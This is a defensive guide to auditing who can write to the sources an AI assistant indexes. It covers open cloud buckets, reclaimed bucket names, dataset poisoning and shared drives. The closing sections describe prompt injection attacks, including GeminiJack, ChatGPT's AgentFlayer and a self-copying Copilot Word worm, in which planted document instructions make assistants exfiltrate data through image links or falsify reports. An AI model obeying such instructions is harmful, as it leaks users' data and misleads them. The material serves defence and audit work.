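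The auditor asks who can read the account keys and whether the account accepts them. Owners can turn off key access, which also disables the tokens made with those keys. If they can't, they can replace a key, which cancels every token made with it. Storage logs, if the owner has enabled them, show which requests used a token, a key or a personal sign-in. The auditor also checks who holds roles that permit writing, such as Storage Blob Data Contributor, and whether any of them are guests from other organisations.

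In 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found a link that Microsoft's AI researchers had published on GitHub so that people could download image recognition models. The token in the link covered the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. It also gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone with the link could have changed or deleted files. The token was due to expire in 2051. Wiz reported it in June, Microsoft cancelled it within two days, and Wiz published its findings that September.

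The important detail for planting content is the write permission, although most coverage was about the leaked data. People were downloading models from that account because they trusted Microsoft, and a stranger with the token could have altered the files. A check for anonymous access would have missed the problem because access depended on the token.

### How often strangers could write to buckets

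The largest measurement of write access dates from before the cloud companies changed their defaults. *Stratosphere* (Cable et al., 2021) gathered the names of 2.1 million existing buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Some names came from search engines, public code and records of internet traffic, and others came from software that learned how people name buckets.

The researchers checked write access by reading buckets' access control lists (ACLs) rather than by uploading files. Strangers could see the ACLs of about a quarter of Amazon's public buckets and a fifth of Google's, so the researchers could check only those.

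| Buckets with a readable ACL | Number | Writable by strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, public | 25,587 | 3,429 (13.4%) |
| Amazon, private | 11,753 | 566 (4.8%) |
| Google, public | 13,539 | 818 (6.0%) |
| Google, private | 114,817 | 66 (0.06%) |

"Public" here means that anyone could list the files. A search for public buckets would therefore miss the 566 private Amazon buckets that strangers could write to. Strangers could change the permissions in 636 private Amazon buckets.

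The 13.4% figure probably overstates the problem among public buckets in general. An owner who lets strangers read the ACL may be careless about other permissions too. A lower limit is easy to work out. The 25,587 buckets were 23.54% of the Amazon public buckets in the study, which makes about 108,700 in all. Even if none of the others were writable, the share would be

$$\frac{3{,}429}{108{,}700} \approx 3.2\%$$

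The true share could also exceed this limit because the researchers could not see write access granted by bucket policies.

Cable and colleagues also found signs that strangers had written to public buckets. They searched for identical files that appeared in many buckets and found 7,475 warning messages in 4,769 public buckets, nearly all on Amazon. People who scan for open buckets had left the messages to tell owners that anyone could write there. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, from one week to eight years later. The researchers conclude that these owners did not notice the warnings, though some may have seen and ignored them, and some uploads may have been automated. Either way, the bucket stayed in use with a stranger's file in it.

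If an assistant reads from a publicly writable bucket, a well-meant warning file left there is also a small test of whether outside content can reach the assistant's index. A connector that accepts text files would pass the warning on for indexing like any other document.

### What strangers did when they found an open bucket

To see what visitors do with open buckets, Cable and colleagues set up honeypots, which are decoys that record everyone who accesses them. In October 2020 they put 35 buckets on each of the three clouds and let anyone read and write. By January 2021 the buckets had logged 563 requests. Some visitors checked what they were allowed to do, but nobody uploaded anything.

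*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment with a different result. The researchers ran 112 writable Amazon buckets for six months from February 2022. Visitors from more than 100 internet addresses uploaded 206 files, of which 188 were empty, which suggests that most uploaders were only testing whether they could write. Two files contained warnings to the owner. The researchers also found four different malicious files across 16 buckets, including one that would give an attacker remote control of a computer that ran it.

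The names and contents of the buckets may explain the difference. The earlier decoys were empty, while Izhikevich and colleagues filled theirs with tempting files, such as a fake client list, and named many after well-known companies. Only buckets with company names, or names from the word lists of common scanning tools, received uploads. The 40 buckets with random 16-character names received none, even though the researchers had leaked half of those names on sites such as GitHub and Twitter.

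A hard-to-guess name reduces casual uploads, but it doesn't protect a bucket from someone who knows the name. Former suppliers know it, and an assistant that shows users the address of each source document may reveal it.

Visitors found the first bucket within 40 minutes, but the first upload came after ten days. Among buckets that received uploads, the first arrived after an average of 71 days. An owner who opens a bucket by mistake and closes it the same afternoon has probably avoided random uploads, but an owner who leaves it open for a year has good reason to check for unfamiliar files.

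In a second experiment, in October 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues named 120 buckets after large American companies and put a document with login details for a decoy server in each. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document, and eight people or groups tried to use the details, making over 3,000 attempts in total. Three of them followed an instruction in the document to add a three-digit number to the password and tried all 1,000 possibilities. Attackers of this kind read what they find and adapt to it, as someone planting a convincing document would also have to do.

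Owners cannot count on the cloud provider to tell them about an open bucket. AWS warned Cable and colleagues after about four months. It contacted Izhikevich and colleagues about only four of their 232 buckets, and in some of those cases it was passing on a report from someone who had noticed the bucket.

These studies establish that strangers write to open buckets, but they provide no observed case of those files reaching an AI assistant's index. That step is inferred from how connectors work. The decoys did not feed an AI assistant, and the researchers did not follow any stranger's file from a real bucket into an index. Their fieldwork on uploads also took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few companies had an assistant worth targeting this way. The Microsoft token is not an observed case either, because Wiz found an exposure, not an attack.

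### What has changed since 2021

Amazon blocks public access by default in buckets created on or after 28 April 2023, according to AWS's *ACCT.08*. These buckets are therefore much less likely to accept files from anyone on the internet. Older buckets, which often hold a company's accumulated documents, did not get the new default.

The block also leaves old uploads in place. If a bucket was open in 2019 and its owner closed it in 2023, a file a stranger added in between is still there unless someone deleted it. An assistant connected to the bucket in 2026 will index the file on its first run. The auditor should therefore ask both whether the bucket is open now and when it was last open.

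Datadog's yearly studies are the best recent evidence on cloud settings because the company can see inside its customers' accounts. None of their figures measures who can write to a bucket, though the studies are sometimes cited as evidence that open buckets are becoming rare.

| Edition | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.48% of Amazon buckets were public, against 1.5% in 2023 | Whether anyone can download the files |
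| 2024 | 79% of Amazon buckets had a public access block, against 73% in 2023 | Whether all four settings were on, which stops public reading and public writing |
| 2024 | 2.6% of Azure containers were public, against 5% in 2023 | Anonymous reading |
| 2025 | Adoption of public access blocks was levelling off | Use of the blocks |
| 2026 | 55% of organisations had a data perimeter on AWS, against 40% in 2025 | Whether at least one policy limits access by account, organisation or network |

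In the 2024 edition, Datadog counted an Amazon bucket as public if its policy let anyone use `GetObject` and the relevant block on public access was off. This excluded buckets where strangers could use only `PutObject` and buckets that were open only through their ACLs. The 1.48% therefore cannot be compared with the 13.4% in *Stratosphere* to show that the problem has shrunk. The 1.48% is the share of all Datadog customers' buckets that were publicly readable by policy, and the 13.4% is the share of writable buckets among public buckets with visible ACLs.

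The 79% figure is the most relevant to planting, because a bucket with all four settings on cannot accept files from the public through an access control list or policy. In September 2024, about a fifth of the buckets lacked that protection. Most of these were presumably closed to strangers, but a single policy mistake could have opened them.

The 2026 edition reports on data perimeters, which are rules that accept requests only from expected accounts or networks, and no longer gives a share of public buckets. Datadog counted an organisation as having a data perimeter if any of its policies contained a suitable condition, so one protected bucket could be enough. It did not check which actions the policies covered, so a company that had copied Tafani-Dereeper's example would count even though the example does not restrict uploads. Only 0.4% of organisations used resource control policies,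 which can protect every bucket at once. Most relied on the policies of individual buckets, so an auditor will usually have to check buckets one by one.

### The insurer's buckets A and B

The auditor can now settle the first two rows of the insurer's inventory. As before, the details are invented.

| Check | A: policy wordings | B: claims form |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 2019 | 2024 |
| ACLs | Off since 2023 | Off |
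| Accounts and programs that can write | Policy team, nightly copy job | Claims form program |
| Outside accounts or vendor roles that can write | None | None |
| Block Public Access | All four settings, for the whole account | All four settings, for the whole account |
| Upload links | None found in code or logs | One for each attachment, valid for 12 hours |
| Can an outsider write? | Only through B | Yes, through the form |

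Bucket A was created before Amazon changed its defaults, so the auditor also checks its history. The insurer's configuration records go back to 2019 and show no public write grant. Without these records, the auditor would have had to compare the older files with the policy team's list of publications.

Anyone on the internet can put a document into bucket B, even though both buckets pass every test for public access and Access Analyzer reports nothing for either. The claims form gives each visitor a presigned URL, and S3 accepts the file because the form's program created the link. The program picks a new random name each time, so one customer can't overwrite another's letter. But customers can replace their own letters for up to 12 hours, even after a claims handler has read them. The nightly job then copies the current version into bucket A.

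Row B is therefore open to any outsider, because the form requires it. In row A, 11,100 documents come from the policy team and 900 from the public. Tightening A's permissions would not separate them, since the copy job is an authorised writer. The insurer could make the links expire sooner, which would leave less time to swap a file but would still let strangers submit one. Sending the copies to their own bucket and connecting it as a separate source would be more useful. The claims team could still ask about the letters, and each chunk's address would show that its text came from the public form. The 900 copies already in A would also have to move.

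The auditor cannot repeat these checks for D and E because the insurer has no right to read their settings. Both belong to other organisations, and E's name may have passed to a new owner.

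## Storage that belongs to someone else or has changed hands

When a source belongs to another organisation, as buckets D and E do, the auditor has to ask the owner who can write to it. The owner may also have changed since someone set up the connector, because cloud companies let new customers reuse the names of deleted buckets.

Open datasets also belong in this group. A team that indexes a public encyclopedia depends on editors it doesn't know. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each address can have a different owner, so the auditor should record the owner of each one.

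### How a bucket name passes to a new owner

Most Amazon S3 buckets share one pool of names. When an owner deletes one of these buckets, anyone can create a new bucket with the same name, according to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*. S3 identifies buckets by name, so the new owner may receive requests meant for the old bucket.

Suppose a connector reads a vendor's manuals from a bucket every week:

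1. The vendor closes and deletes the bucket, and the next sync fails.
2. A stranger creates a bucket with the same name and lets anyone read it.
3. The next sync succeeds. The name in the settings still matches, and so does the connector's permission to read, because a bucket's identifier in AWS permissions contains the name but no account number.
4. The stranger's files enter the index under the address of the vendor's old bucket.

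The stranger owns the new bucket and needs no write permission on anything the assistant's operator controls, so checking the operator's own buckets would find nothing. Bedrock's managed connector also picks up deletions, so the same sync would probably remove the vendor's real manuals from the index.

In *The Global Namespace Risk*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the reverse situation, in which a service sends data to a bucket. The researchers deleted the destination bucket, recreated it under another account, and saw the data arrive there on both Google Cloud and AWS. On Google Cloud, the service's settings still looked valid, so an auditor who read only the settings would have missed the change. Google has since changed how its routing services treat their destination buckets. Unit 42 had not found a real attacker using the technique.

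### What the cloud companies have changed

On 12 March 2026, AWS introduced bucket names that cannot pass to another account (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). These names end with the owner's account number, the region and "-an", as in `manuals-111122223333-us-west-2-an`. AWS blocks other accounts from creating a bucket with that ending, even after the owner deletes the original. A forgotten connector that still points to the deleted bucket would therefore get an error instead of a stranger's files. An auditor can also check the account number in the name against the partner's.

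The new names cost nothing extra, and a company can require its staff to use them. But they are optional, and owners cannot rename existing buckets, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. An owner who wants the protection has to create a new bucket, copy the data to it and give everyone the new address. Neglected buckets are the most likely to end up abandoned, and they will probably keep their old names.

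| Service | When another customer can take a deleted name | Names reserved for one account |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | After deletion, for names in the shared pool | Since March 2026, if the owner chooses one |
| Google Cloud Storage | Usually within seconds, or after weeks or longer if the owner deleted the whole project | None announced from December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Azure Storage | After 14 days by default | Not offered for storage accounts, whose names return to general use |

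The Google entries come from Google Cloud's guide to buckets and its *Cloud Storage release notes*. Google requires proof of domain ownership for bucket names that contain dots, although domains can change hands too. On Azure, the relevant name is that of the storage account, which holds the containers. Venkateswarlu (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question site, explains that Azure reserves the name of a deleted account while the owner can still restore it, then releases the name to any customer.

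A stranger can also take a bucket name before the intended owner does. Google's Agentspace, since renamed Gemini Enterprise, used predictable bucket names for error logs and for temporary storage during data imports. An attacker could create those buckets before a customer first used the service, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1727 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that versions after 12 December 2025 have the fix and that customers don't need to do anything. This case is close to document ingestion, but the NVD entry describes a flaw that exposed information and does not mention planted documents.

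### watchTowr's abandoned buckets

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began registering the names of deleted S3 buckets that websites, software and documentation still pointed to. Its *8 Million Requests Later* (2025) reports that the company took over about 150 names for a little more than $400, including the cost of logging, and that the buckets received over 8 million requests in two months.

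The requests came from government networks in the United States, Britain, Australia and other countries, and from military networks, banks, universities, large companies and security companies. Most were for software and the files used to set it up, such as updates, virtual machine images, templates for building cloud systems and settings for remote-access devices. watchTowr recorded the requests but did not send anything harmful back.

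The study shows that systems keep requesting files from an address long after its owner has abandoned it. It does not show an AI connector doing so, which is an inference from how connectors use bucket names. The sample came from governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects, so it cannot show how common abandoned names are in general.

watchTowr introduces the study with an anonymised story about a document. A researcher clicks on a link to a PDF report on a security company's website and finds that the bucket no longer exists. watchTowr considers this minor, about as serious as taking over a dead link. That is fair when one person clicks and gets the wrong file, but an assistant that indexed the file could repeat its contents to everyone who asked about the subject.

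Connectors also normally collect documents such as PDFs without the signature check that protects some software. Some of the requests came from apt and yum, two programs that install software on Linux. Both check the publisher's cryptographic signature, so watchTowr could not simply have supplied a false update.

AWS blocked anyone from recreating the roughly 150 buckets, but the block covers only the names that watchTowr handed over. In a statement in SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*, AWS attributed the problem to customers who had deleted buckets that other people's applications still used. It also pointed to an owner check it had offered since 2020.

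### Changes after a review and edits before a sync

A source can also change while its address and owner stay the same. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways of using such changes to tamper with training data. Both are relevant to an index, though not equally.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an attack called split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain expires after the curator saw a harmless picture there, anyone who buys it can show later users something else. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in the dataset and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the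 targeted image in 60% of trials.

New datasets had the same weakness. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

The second method, frontrunning poisoning, depends on timing. Wikipedia makes a full copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and developers often train models on these copies. The program copies articles in a predictable order, so an outsider can estimate when it will reach a particular one, usually to within about half an hour. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits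 themselves, and note that bans and limits on editing would probably reduce the figure.

Split-view poisoning applies fully to an index that re-syncs. People who had already downloaded a dataset were safe from later changes, but a connector fetches the files repeatedly. If someone at the insurer reviews D's files in January, that review does not cover what the connector collects in February.

Frontrunning carries over too, but its effect is usually temporary. Suppose a false statement stays in a source for ten minutes and the connector syncs once a week. If the edit comes at a random time, the chance that a sync catches it is

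$$\frac{10}{7 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the outsider knows when the sync runs, they are almost certain to succeed. The false text should stay in the index for about a week, until the next sync replaces it with the corrected version, whereas a Wikipedia copy keeps it permanently. Syncing daily would cut this to about a day but give the outsider seven chances a week instead of one. The false text can last much longer if the import runs only once, or if the outsider added a whole new file and the connector does not track deletions.

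### Checks on storage the auditor cannot inspect

The auditor starts by requesting every address in the connector settings, the copy jobs and the code. If a request returns a "does not exist" error for a bucket, anyone may be able to claim its name. A successful request shows only that somebody owns the bucket, so the auditor also looks at the sync history. Several weeks of failures followed by a success could mean that the name has a new owner. For ordinary web addresses, the auditor can look up when someone last bought the domain, as Carlini and colleagues did.

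The connector should refuse to read from a bucket unless the expected account owns it. On AWS, a program can include the expected owner's 12-digit account number in its request, and S3 rejects the request if that account doesn't own the bucket. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* describes a separate setting for checking the source bucket's owner when a program copies files between buckets, which matters for jobs that import a partner's documents. The auditor should get the account number from the contract or a known contact at the partner, not from a file in the bucket.

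Bedrock's managed product requires this number for buckets in other accounts. The number is optional in the customer-managed version, according to AWS's *S3DataSourceConfiguration*, so the auditor should check that someone has filled it in. The connector's permissions can contain the same restriction. AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) includes a policy that lets the connector list and read files only if a named account owns the bucket.

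On Google Cloud, a bucket's metadata includes the number of the project that owns it and a "generation" number, according to Google Cloud's *Buckets*. If the partner lets the auditor read these, comparing them each month should reveal a change of owner.

An owner check does not show whether the files are trustworthy. AWS warns that its check does not cover the bucket's settings or past state. If the partner has left the bucket open to uploads, a stranger's file will pass the check because the right account still owns it.

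The insurer can use hashes to detect changes in the files themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Someone reviews a document and stores its hash $h$. At each sync, a program calculates the hash of the file it receives, $H(x')$, and accepts the file only if $H(x') = h$. Pinning a version number is simpler, but it works only if the partner doesn't alter a version after publishing it.

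Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in one dataset from 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million still online, only 1.1 million matched exactly, so a strict check would have rejected the other 62%. Many of these had probably just changed size or format. Documents can change similarly, such as when a partner re-exports its manuals with a new logo. Hash checks therefore suit standards and old manuals better than weekly price lists.

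A more flexible method is to copy the partner's files into a bucket the insurer owns, have someone review new and changed files, and let the connector read only the approved copies. A delay without review can also help if other people are correcting the source. On English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues found that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Waiting would help much less with a partner's bucket that nobody monitors.

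Finally, the insurer should remove dead addresses from the settings and code, and delete from the index any documents that came from them. It should do the same for the addresses of its own buckets before deleting the buckets. Google Cloud suggests emptying an unneeded bucket but keeping it, so that nobody else can take the name.

| Check | What can still get through | Cost in freshness |
|---|---|---|
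| Request every address | Files from a new owner of the same name | None |
| Require the owner's account number | Bad files in the right owner's bucket | None, unless the partner changes accounts and syncing stops |
| Pin a version | Changes made without a new version number | New versions wait for approval |
| Pin a hash | Errors that were in the file at its review | Every change waits for approval |
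| Copy and review | Errors the reviewer does not recognise | The time the review takes |
| Retire dead addresses | Addresses that nobody found | None, but the assistant loses those documents |

The owner check is the most worthwhile measure because it stops a new owner's files without delaying anyone else's. The insurer should use it for every outside bucket that supports it, and save reviews for sources where a false statement would do real harm.

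### The insurer's buckets D and E

The insurer can now complete rows D and E of its inventory. Again, the details are invented, and both buckets are on Amazon S3.

| Check | D: repair partner | E: closed vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bucket exist? | Yes | No |
| Owner's account number | Matches the one the partner gave by phone | None |
| Sync history | No gaps | Every sync has failed since the vendor closed |
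| Who can write? | Partner's staff and its web agency, according to the partner | Nobody now, but anyone with an AWS account could try to register the name |
| Newest document in the index | Last week | Before the vendor closed |
| Action | Keep, with an owner check and reviewed copies | Remove the source and its 400 documents |

D is open to outsiders by arrangement, since the partner's staff can write to it. The partner sends a copy of the bucket's policy, which lets the public read files but not add them. The auditor records this as the partner's evidence because the insurer cannot confirm that the policy is current or complete. Block Public Access is not fully enabled on the bucket, because that would stop the public from reading it, so a mistake in the policy could open the bucket to public uploads.

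D holds 2,800 repair manuals and 200 price lists. The insurer sets up a weekly job that checks who owns D and copies the files into the insurer's own bucket, which the connector reads instead of D. The job copies manuals without review if their hashes match the approved versions, while new and changed ones wait for a monthly review. An employee checks the price lists within one working day, because customers would notice month-old prices.

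For E, the unbroken run of failed syncs suggests the connector never collected a stranger's files under the vendor's name. The 400 documents are still a problem because nobody can now find out who could write to the bucket while the vendor was in business. The insurer deletes them along with the source, making sure the connector's deletion policy is not set to "Retain". If staff still need a particular document, someone who knows the subject can review it and put it in a bucket the insurer owns.

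The index then holds 39,600 documents. Just under 10% of them (3,900) come from the public claims form or the repair partner. The auditor has not yet checked the shared folder and staff drives.

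## Shared drives, editable links and files shared in from outside

The insurer's two remaining sources are shared drives. Source C is a folder of procedures in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for team files, and source F is the staff's Google Drive accounts. Administrators usually decide who can write to a bucket, but on a shared drive any employee may be able to let an outsider edit a file. Outsiders can also share their own files with employees without being invited to.

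### Three routes into a drive

An employee can create a link that lets anyone who has it edit a document. The organisation owns the document, and staff may have relied on it for years. An outsider who gets the link in a forwarded email can change one sentence, and the connector will collect the new version under the same address, title and author.

An outsider can also write a document in their own account and share it with an employee, which takes only the employee's email address. Some connectors index everything an employee can open, so the document can enter the index even if the employee never opens it. The outsider owns the document and can change it after an employee has checked it.

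Organisations also invite outsiders into folders and workspaces as guests. Google, for example, lets a company add people with outside Google accounts to a shared drive. Unlike people who hold an open link, guests are known to the organisation, but they often keep their access after a project ends. Files that a guest adds to a Google shared drive or a SharePoint site belong to the organisation, so a list of file owners will not show which ones came from guests. In an ordinary Google Drive folder, guests own the files they add.

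| Route | Who owns the file | What the outsider needs | Does excluding outside owners stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable link | The organisation | The link | No |
| File shared in | The outsider | An employee's email address | Yes |
| Guest contributor | Usually the organisation | An invitation | Usually not |

### What connectors collect from Google Drive

When an employee asks a question, Google's Gemini Enterprise searches Drive live and combines the results with those from other sources, according to Google. It searches with the employee's access and does not accept service accounts or personal Gmail accounts.

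Google's "Include cross-domain documents" setting lets users search documents owned outside the organisation, according to *Manage web app features*. When the setting is off, Google tells customers to keep their documents in a shared drive that the company owns or to give the documents an owner inside the company. Having it off should exclude files that outsiders own and share in, but a company document still qualifies for search even if an outsider can edit it through a link or as a guest.

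Administrators can also limit the search to certain folders or shared drives, or exclude some and search the rest. A list of included folders is safer, because a new folder stays out of the search until someone adds it. Google warns that when a program updates these settings, its request must repeat every list the company wants to keep. An administrator who sends only a new list of folders could accidentally remove the list of shared drives.

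Connectors from other companies work differently. The AWS connector that the insurer uses for F copies files into the index, including files other people have shared with staff. Microsoft says its Google Drive connector also copies files and keeps Drive's list of who may read each one. Atlassian's *Connect Google Drive to Teamwork Graph* describes a connector that indexes with organisation-wide access but uses an employee's own access when they ask a question. ServiceNow's *Google Drive external content connector* describes one that reads only eligible shared drives, which should leave out files that outsiders share with individual employees.

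A company with several connectors may find it easier to change Drive's sharing settings. Google lets administrators turn off sharing with outsiders, which also ends outsiders' access to files that staff shared earlier. Administrators can also block outsiders from sharing files with staff. Together these settings close all three routes for every connector, but staff can no longer work with partners in Drive. A company can make exceptions for particular departments, or allow sharing only with domains it trusts.

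### What connectors collect from SharePoint and OneDrive

Microsoft says its office software assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses only work files that the person asking is allowed to open. In 2024 guidance, it added that these include widely shared files the person may not know about. It also said that staff sometimes save important files in folders that outsiders can open, because they don't check the permissions. Microsoft was concerned about leaks, but outsiders who can also edit such a folder can add text alongside the important files.

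Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) found that when a file is shared through a company-wide link, Copilot can use it for an employee only after that employee opens the link. This makes it harder to get Copilot to use a new file, but someone with an editing link can still change a file that Copilot already uses.

Google's cross-domain setting filters files by owner. That would be less useful on SharePoint, where files in a site belong to the organisation, whoever uploaded them, so the auditor has to check who can contribute to each site instead. When the owner of a file in another organisation's SharePoint shares it with an employee, the file stays where it is. The auditor should use a harmless file to test whether the assistant can find files shared this way.

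Other products need a connector to read SharePoint. The Azure AI Search connector can use a person's permissions or, as Microsoft recommends, its own identity. According to Microsoft, the connector can copy SharePoint's read permissions into the index only if it uses its own identity. AWS has the same requirement for Bedrock, which then checks each document against SharePoint before using it in an answer.

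The insurer's folder C does not meet this requirement, because an employee connected it with a personal sign-in. The assistant therefore does not check who may read C's documents, so text that an outsider plants there could reach every user, including customers.

### Why reader permissions do not stop planting

For a document $d$, let $R(d)$ be the people who can read it and $W(d)$ the people who can write to it. When a user $u$ asks a question, an assistant that respects permissions uses $d$ only if

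$$u \in R(d)$$

This protects secrecy. An employee who cannot open the salary file will not get salaries from the assistant. For an outsider $o$ to influence the answer through $d$, two things must be true:

$$o \in W(d) \quad \text{and} \quad u \in R(d)$$

The assistant checks only $R(d)$, the set of people who can read the document, and a planted document is supposed to pass that check. An outsider who owns the file also controls $R(d)$ and can add an employee to it by sharing the file with them.

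Suppose someone posing as a broker shares a document called "Storm damage limits 2026" with one of the insurer's claims handlers. The handler later asks the assistant for the limit on storm damage. The permission check correctly finds that the handler may read the document, and the assistant repeats the false figure in it.

Reader permissions limit how many people a planted document can affect. The false figure can reach only employees who have access to the document, whereas the same text in folder C could reach everyone. The outsider can share the document with more people, but each additional recipient might notice it.

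Tests of permissions usually cover what a user or an assistant may read. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compared how Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise handled SharePoint files in May 2026. All four refused a file that the user could not open and read an ordinary file that the user could. The favourable result for Microsoft's rivals is easy to believe, because Microsoft had an interest in making them look worse and did report that they ignored some of its other data protection rules. Every condition in the comparison concerned read access, so an assistant could pass all of them and still answer from a stranger's document.

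Microsoft also recommends that assistants search files live instead of keeping copies, because a copy can retain old permissions until the next sync. With live search, a planted file stops influencing answers sooner once deleted, but the organisation has no ingestion step at which to screen new files.

### GeminiJack

In December 2025, Noma Security published an attack on Gemini Enterprise that it called GeminiJack. An outsider could plant a document that made the assistant search a company's private data and send the results out.

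The outsider wrote an ordinary-looking Google Doc containing instructions for the assistant and shared it with someone at the company. A calendar invitation or an email also worked. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma as saying that the outsider could share the document without a notification, so the employee might not know the document was there.

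Nobody had to click on anything because the company had already given the assistant access to its data. Noma explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that an administrator chose the sources once, and the assistant could then search them for every question. If the planted document was about budgets, the assistant retrieved it with the genuine files when an employee asked for the company's budgets, and treated its instructions as part of the employee's request.

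The assistant could reach Gmail, Calendar, Docs and any other part of Google Workspace that the company had connected. It searched them for terms the outsider had chosen, such as "confidential" or "salary". *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025), which quotes Noma's report at length, states that the assistant stayed within the data it had permission to use. Reader permissions therefore limited what the attack could take but did not prevent it.

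The assistant's answer leaked the data through an image stored on the outsider's server, with the search results added to the image's web address. When the employee's browser requested the image to display it, it sent the search results to that server. The employee still received the budget information and had little reason to suspect anything.

Paganini reports that an attacker could have used one planted document to extract years of email and whole collections of documents, an estimate of what the assistant could reach.

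Noma reported the flaw to Google on the day it found it, which Paganini gives as "05/06/25". Infosecurity Magazine places this in June and SecurityWeek in May, probably because they read the date in different orders. Google confirmed the report in August, and the two companies finished the fix by November.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two so that Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language model features. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had dealt with the flaw. But Noma's head of research said in SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Customers therefore cannot tell whether Google now cleans documents, handles them differently in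 the prompt or does something else.

Excluding files that outsiders own might have stopped the shared document, but not the email or the calendar invitation. If an assistant searches mailboxes and calendars, the auditor should list them as sources that anyone with an employee's email address can write to.

### A document uploaded to ChatGPT

The security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attack worked only if the user had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT and put the outsider's document into a conversation, for example to get a summary.

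Hidden instructions in the document told ChatGPT to search the user's Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and to send them in the address of an image. OpenAI already checked image addresses to prevent such leaks, and the check blocked the researchers' first attempt. They then used an address at a well-known cloud service, which passed the check, and the attack worked. The account does not report a later fix.

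The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the user was enough for the attack to work. In Zenity Labs' own account, which is the better authority on what the researchers did, the user uploads the file. If the user has to upload the document, the planted text enters through the upload and Drive is only where the data is taken from, so stricter sharing settings would not have prevented the attack. Connector settings also don't list the files that staff upload to an assistant, so an audit of those settings alone would miss this source.

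### A document that copies its instructions into others

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, described a different kind of attack in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026). In it, an employee writing a report with Copilot in Word uses an outside document as a source. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot change the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another, the same thing happens.

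In the demonstration, Copilot quietly halved the financial figures in a report. The new report also contained the instructions, so the worm kept spreading after the original document was gone. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the employee does not always have to attach the outside document, because Copilot can find it while searching the employee's OneDrive for relevant material.

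Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and tried two fixes. An updated editing feature went live on 3 April and blocked Måløy's original wording, but new wording worked on 9 April. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy reproduced the attack the next day on the still newer GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that he offered Microsoft two more weeks. The attack still worked when he published. He withheld the wording and advised customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, check them before using them with Copilot, and review the results before sharing them.

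The attack weakens any audit that relies on ownership. An employee owns the second report and is listed as its author, and the file sits in an internal folder, but some of its text came from an outsider. Copilot moved that text into an internal file, much as the insurer's nightly job copied files from an open bucket into a closed one. The auditor should therefore include writing assistants among the programs to trace, and ask which documents staff use with them.

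All three attacks were demonstrations by researchers, not incidents at real companies. Noma and Zenity sell security for AI systems, so they benefit from alarming findings. But Google and Microsoft confirmed the attacks on their own products, which makes the GeminiJack and Word results more credible.

### Google's layered defences

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), published four months after Noma's disclosure, describes how Google defends its Workspace assistant. Google combines several kinds of protection because it expects each to miss some attacks.

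Fixed rules can require the user to confirm an action, remove dangerous URLs or limit which tools the assistant can use in sequence. Engineers can change these rules quickly when they learn of a new attack. Separate machine learning models scan for malicious content. Google also refines the instructions it gives its language models and trains Gemini to ignore commands in documents.

Google looks for new attacks using its own testers, automated tools, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of each attack, uses some to train its defences and keeps others for testing. It measures a defence by running simulated attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. Gavish reports that Gemini has become much better at ignoring planted instructions but gives no success rates, so a customer cannot calculate the remaining risk.

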